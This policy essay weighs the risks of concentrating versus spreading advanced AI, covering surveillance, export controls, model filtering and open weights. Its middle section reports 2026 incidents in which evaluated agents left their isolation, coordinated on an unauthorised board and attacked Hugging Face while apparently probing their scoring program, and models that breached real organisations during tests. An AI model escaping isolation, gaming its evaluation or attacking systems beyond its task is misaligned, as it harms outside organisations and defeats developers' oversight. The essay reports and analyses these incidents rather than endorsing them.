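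In June 2026 Howard suggested a different rule for anyone who wants to slow down self-improving AI. According to a thread that Willison quotes, the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard says that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but the second-best laboratory could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would still narrow the leader's advantage, which matters more to Howard because he doesn't want AI research to slow down.

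### Could strict control create more dangerous people?

Bostrom thinks a sufficiently vulnerable world might need very intrusive policing, in the extreme case constant surveillance of everyone. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that this could enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilisation. Membership of this group can change, and he suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of its members.

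Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian and radicalises more people, which seems to justify more surveillance.

Whether the circle defeats its purpose depends on how effective the surveillance is. If it stops 90% of attacks, attempts would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stops only half, they would only have to double.

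A novel is not evidence of how large the effect is. Some of the clearest cases of people who wanted mass death come from democracies, including Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and Eric Harris in the United States, though dictatorships may leave fewer public records. Ćirković presents his idea as an addition to Bostrom's, and accepts that drastic surveillance might be necessary if the world turned out unlucky enough. His argument applies more to monitoring everyone's use of AI than to reducing the number of companies that build it.

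### Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, is building a decentralised system called Hyperon. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve, and he wants to run it on a blockchain network with no central owner. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues that this design is the best available bet for avoiding human catastrophe. He says that whether decentralisation is safe depends on seven "hinges".

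| Hinge | What it asks | What Goertzel intends |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a giant data centre? | It runs on ordinary machines in many places |
| Observability | Can people see what it is doing? | They can read its reasoning |
| Takeoff | Does it improve gradually or suddenly? | He doesn't know, but people can inspect each step |
| Forkability | Can somebody copy it and run it alone? | They can copy the code but not the whole network |
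| Lead-scaling | Does the network stay ahead of a copy? | More participants make it improve faster |
| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage favour attack or defence? | Thousands of independent participants find and fix problems |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | Participants share control under constitutional limits |

His argument starts with the chokepoint, because if AGI can run anywhere, nobody can choose to keep it in a few hands. But the idea that AGI can run anywhere is a prediction about Hyperon, which has not produced an AGI. The most capable models still come from companies with enormous numbers of chips.

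Goertzel calls forkability the crux. He agrees that anyone can copy an ordinary open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but in his network, much of the intelligence would come from many agents working together and continually updating a shared picture of the world. Anyone who stole a copy would lose that cooperation and fall further behind as the network improved.

This would prevent a thief from dominating the network, but a thief could cause a catastrophe without dominating it. Goertzel recognises this problem and asks what would happen if an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network were enough for a terrorist group to create a bioweapon that killed most of humanity. He answers that secrecy at large companies would not reliably prevent this either, which may be true but does not make his network safe. A malicious participant might also misuse the network without copying it.

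The question of stewardship, on which the argument depends, is also unresolved. Goertzel admits that wealthy participants could capture the voting system, and that a state might rebuild enough of the network outside it. He promises a technical answer to copying in a second essay, but says his team has no proven solution for governance.

His argument is therefore less favourable to today's open models than its title suggests. He rejects both closed corporate laboratories and an uncoordinated swarm of opaque open-weight models. GLM-5.3 is much more like the models in that swarm than anything he recommends.

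### Is the most reckless actor an outsider?

In 2026, models from two of the best-funded AI companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. People who want advanced AI kept in fewer hands usually assume that the remaining holders would be the careful ones, and these break-ins cast doubt on that.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

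In an investigation published on 26 August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

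These cases show that money and expertise do not prevent serious accidents, and that a developer may not know what its own agents are doing. They also weaken Howard's distinction between developing a model, which he considers harmless, and using it, because an agent with internet access can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended to attack these organisations, so the incidents are not evidence about deliberate misuse, including how many people want to cause mass harm or how much a model would help them. Nor do they show that large companies are more careless than small ones. Large companies run more agents, test more dangerous abilities and face more scrutiny, whereas a hobbyist whose agent broke into a server might never find out.

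Concentrating advanced AI in fewer hands would have mixed effects on such accidents. Fewer developers would probably run fewer dangerous tests. A single project could apply the same precautions everywhere, but it could spread its mistakes just as widely, and outsiders might hear less about them. As an independent company, Hugging Face could announce the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

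### Weighing two different failures

When many actors hold dangerous AI, the main fear is that one of them causes a disaster. Measures to prevent this can make it more likely that a single actor dominates, and that actor could be bad, or well-meaning but wrong, with nobody else strong enough to correct it.

Suppose that each holder of advanced AI independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. With 1,000 holders, a catastrophe is almost certain. With five the chance is 4.9%, and with one it is 1%. Going from 1,000 holders to five removes about 95 percentage points of risk, while going from five to one removes only 3.9. That last reduction is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3.9 points to the risk of something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. If racing between the five raises each one's risk to 3%, their combined risk is 14%, and a single holder would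 be safer as long as it added less than 13 points to the risk of such an outcome.

The percentages are invented, but they show how someone can consistently oppose both a single project and the release of every model. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by Asawa and Gonzalez, rejects the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons that could compete with the companies. Under either approach, someone would still have to decide who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities.

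Whether it would be safer to concentrate AGI depends partly on how long a small group could keep it to itself. If others caught up within six months, concentration would bring only a short delay, though that might still be valuable if defenders used it. The answer also depends on how likely each holder is to cause a disaster in a particular field, and whether one careful project could protect everyone from the rest. People would also have to judge how bad a lasting dictatorship is compared with the death of billions, which is partly a moral question.

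The hardest question to answer is whether checks on a dominant project would survive once it became powerful. Researchers can study a small part of this now by having one team train a secret loyalty into a model and another try to find it without knowing what it is. But these experiments can't show how a government would treat its auditors once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

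## What measures have been proposed, and what does each assume?

Governments can try to contain reckless actors without handing AGI to a single project. They can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and use the delay to prepare, while developers can make the models they publish less useful for mass harm. Bostrom also considers policing everyone closely enough to prevent attacks. Each proposal addresses a different premise of the argument about reckless actors, and each depends on people who may refuse to cooperate.

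### Controlling chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes several measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Governments would treat advanced AI chips much like the material for nuclear weapons and track their location. The chips could have built-in features that confirm where they are or switch them off if smugglers take them abroad. Developers would protect their weights from theft and add safeguards to the models they offer. Against rival governments, the plan relies on deterrence, because a country that seemed about to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project.

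The plan assumes that building a dangerous model takes a lot of scarce chips, and that whoever builds one keeps the weights private. The first assumption still seems to hold for the strongest models. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, and that one source thought the rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. Someone who knows how Moonshot works said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing.

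These are predictions by unnamed people, not measured effects, but a rough calculation shows how much time such a delay could give defenders. Suppose a developer's new model is always five months behind the best when it comes out, and the best models improve steadily. If the developer releases a model every six months, its newest is between five and eleven months behind, or eight on average. If it releases one every year, the average is eleven. The slower schedule would give defenders about three more months, provided that no other developer filled the gap.

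This advantage shrinks as training needs less computation. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 calculations. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then in about 19 months the same chips will be able to produce a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that enforcement has gaps and that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on who can train advanced models and who can run them.

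### Controlling weights

The American government has also tried to control finished models. A rule published in January 2025 restricted exports of some closed model weights, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule did not cover any model whose weights were public. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam recounts that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American institutions. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2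 four days after the original order. GLM-5.2 was weaker, so the order did keep some capability from foreigners, but it also gave them a good reason to prefer a model that the US government could not cut off.

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of a published model, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can't recall a published model, but it can influence who gets the chips to run many copies and regulate the companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. Hosts can check who their customers are and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. None of this affects someone who runs the model on their own machines.

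An article in Just Security argues that controls on publishing models would require developers to verify the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. American courts might also object on free speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

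### China's draft rules

Since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, rules made in Beijing could matter more than rules made in Washington. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

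- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or one of several other measures.

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry cited the risk that malicious groups would use AI technology to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). China therefore accepts at least part of the argument about reckless actors, although the proposed export curbs also protect its companies' intellectual property.

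The two numerical thresholds would not have covered GLM-5.3. It has 320 billion parameters, below the threshold of 2 trillion. According to estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the other threshold, 10^26 calculations. Only the top-ten condition could have covered GLM-5.3, and the draft does not specify which rankings count. A developer could also keep a model just below the parameter threshold.

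The exemptions may matter even more. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The government also promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. If officials grant these to nearly every published model, they will have a record of exports but stop very few. Refusing licences for models that are exceptionally good at hacking could limit the spread of those abilities more than any measure so far.

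### America's voluntary tests

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary programme in which developers can submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. On 4 August officials told leading American companies that the programme would not apply to Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, described a plan to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

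Leaving out Chinese models matters less than it might seem, because the United States can't make a Chinese developer submit a model before release and can download the weights afterwards. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out. Testing after release can warn defenders about what attackers now have, but it can't prevent the release.

Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, replied in effect that regulation would stifle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. Both have a point, since rules written for particular models would age quickly, but the developers who most need testing are the least likely to volunteer for it.

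Other American proposals are mainly about dependence on China. In November the government was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China compares the spread of these models to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where. Knowing where models are running could help a power company that has installed one with a hidden flaw, but it would not help against criminals, who will not disclose what they use.

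### When a partial rule buys time

Nearly all these measures bind only some developers. If one published model can give every attacker a capability, a rule for careful developers does not solve the problem. Bostrom writes that one actor becoming more cautious would do "basically nothing" about a technology that lets individuals cause mass destruction.

The rule may still delay the first publication. Suppose a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability and five others would publish comparable models 5, 7, 8, 10 and 14 months later.

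| Who holds back | When the capability becomes public |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 months |
| The two slowest developers | 5 months |
| The fastest developer | 7 months |
| The three fastest developers | 10 months |

A rule that binds only the fastest developer gives defenders two more months, while one that binds the two slowest gives them no extra time, even though it covers 40% of the developers. If defenders start at once and repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months, the extra time halves the number still exposed. It would help little against a new virus unless somebody had already prepared a vaccine.

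Restraint therefore helps most when it comes from the developer who would otherwise publish first. An American rule that held back only American open-weight models would currently resemble the case in the second row of the table.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Developers can also publish a model but leave out some of what makes it dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. A keyword list flagged documents, and a second program selected which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

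They then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as safeguards that developers add after the main training, which usually fail far sooner. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is much better than a safeguard that anyone can remove for a few thousand dollars. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might find and use what the filter had removed. GLM-5.3 is also more than 40 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be better at working out information missing from its training data.

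Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which is probably why Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its hacking ability. Filtering also protects only the models whose developers use it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends combining technical safeguards with common standards and better preparation by society, which would at least avoid relying on every developer to filter.

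### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how dangerous it would be in the hands of someone who tried hard to misuse it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the company's method, malicious fine-tuning, which trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on security exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

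The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. They come from a 2025 model and are weak evidence about the much stronger ones that developers have published since.

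The method is much better than testing only the unaltered model. It assumes that the developer can do roughly what a later attacker will do. That may be true if the attacker is a lone criminal, but other AI companies also download published models, and training techniques improve. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor but scored more than twice as high on exploitation tests. A worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025 could measure only the capabilities that OpenAI knew how to draw out at the time.

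Comparing each model with those already available also allows danger to grow in small steps. If every developer may publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public, 15 releases at that limit would double the danger. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it might also stop a developer from publishing a model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download.

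### Preparing before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that non-proliferation can work for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so controls would have to cover more people and become more intrusive over time. She would rather use the adaptation buffer to make society more resilient.

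*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence stops it from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. For an engineered virus, criminal penalties might discourage some attempts, checks on DNA orders could stop an attacker who tried anyway, and masks and vaccines would limit an outbreak if those checks failed.

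The checks on DNA show how much has to happen in advance. In the test that Esvelt worked on, nearly every supplier filled an order it should have questioned. It is not enough for most suppliers to improve, because an attacker can keep trying until one accepts. Before a published model can guide a beginner through building a virus:

- Lawmakers have to require every supplier to check both its customers and the sequences they order.
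- Suppliers need a way to notice when someone divides a dangerous sequence between several companies.
- Manufacturers have to build similar checks into machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.
- Inspectors have to place test orders and penalise suppliers who fill them.

If all this takes two years and the buffer lasts six months, the work must begin 18 months before any leading developer has the capability, so waiting for a leading model to demonstrate the danger would be too late. The buffer is long enough to finish installing protections already designed, as Project Glasswing did for some software, but usually too short to pass a law and set up a new inspectorate.

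Adaptation has an important advantage over controls on developers, because it works even if Z.ai, Moonshot or somebody unknown publishes the model. It assumes that an affordable defence exists, which is more plausible for software than for every possible germ. It also assumes that governments will pay for protection against something that has not yet happened.

### Watching laboratories, and watching everyone

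Bostrom suggests several narrower measures for biology. Governments could check the backgrounds of workers in some laboratories, require licences for amateur genetic engineering, and restrict certain instruments. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. He thinks screening laboratory workers would help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when using the discovery still takes expertise and special equipment.

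He is much less hopeful about reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5%.

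Bostrom considers preventive policing as a general solution. In his most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP.

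Making the system reliable would be harder than making it cheap. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them tried to attack and the police stopped 99%, 80 would still succeed. If a single success were enough to end civilisation, the police would have to stop about 99.9999% to keep the overall risk near 1%. Mistakes would also harm innocent people. If the system wrongly accused one person in a thousand each year, it would accuse 8 million people a year, or a thousand for every real member of the residual.

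Policing within countries would not stop attackers who prepared in a country that refused to take part, so Bostrom also proposes global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. He acknowledges that these powers could be disastrous. Better surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual beliefs. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might end everywhere.

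Bostrom does not claim to have weighed these dangers against the benefits, and he warns readers not to conclude from his brief treatment that the objections are weak. He argues that the more likely it is that some future technology will let a few people devastate civilisation, the stronger the reason to build these powers. The case for the narrower laboratory measures does not depend on such a technology being likely, because they are relatively cheap and would also be useful against accidents.

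### The case for open weights

According to Lawfare, a July 2026 industry letter supporting open-weight models, with more than 230 signatories, warned the United States against broad restrictions on them. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese models in retaliation for distillation. An article in Tech Policy Press also calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that this does not justify exempting open models from duties to reduce risk.

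Researchers have tried to make the dispute more precise. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that the research available at the time was insufficient to measure it. Their framework asks six questions, which Epoch AI's Firefox trial can help to answer for GLM-5.3:

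| Question | Attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | A web page that steals a visitor's files |
| How large is the risk without open models? | Skilled people, some with closed models, could already exploit published fixes |
| Which defences already exist? | The browser's own protections and automatic updates |
| What does the open model add? | Attacks at about $1,000 each, with no company that can close the account |
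| How easily can people defend against it? | Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it |
| What remains uncertain? | Whether ordinary criminals could build a set-up like Epoch AI's |

This is more useful than asking whether GLM-5.3 is "dangerous", and it points to a remedy that doesn't restrict anyone. The framework works less well where the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe. Nobody can count past pandemics caused by open models, and a low measured risk may only mean that no capable person has tried yet.

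The Cato Institute puts more weight on the drawbacks of restrictions. It argues that open models are often cheaper and more adaptable, and that they make it harder for a government to control access to information by pressuring a few companies. It also cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where an open model helped, though it wrongly blames Claude for the attack. The point about control is supported by what happened in June, when a business that relied on Fable 5 abruptly lost it because of a letter to one company. But Cato's argument assumes that the harm from misuse stays limited, as it has with most software, and cheaper tools for millions of people would not outweigh the harm from a single engineered pandemic.

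Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. In Just Security, Hedlin argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China, and would leave universities, small companies and many governments to build on Chinese models. Hedlin therefore recommends making safer American open-weight models a national priority.

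The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. It could also make it easier for them to cooperate on safety, which at present may expose them to accusations of forming a cartel.

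Chinese models seem to have weaker safeguards. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Better American models might therefore protect businesses that would otherwise use Chinese ones. They would do much less to stop attackers, who can still use whichever model is most helpful and can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model.

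The proposal also assumes that a model can be both good enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible, but only within a narrow range of capability. That range may already have disappeared for hacking, because a model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 as a programmer would probably also be good at writing exploits. An evaluator could still approve such a model on the basis of marginal risk, since attackers have had GLM-5.3 since August, but would have to reject it under a fixed safety standard.
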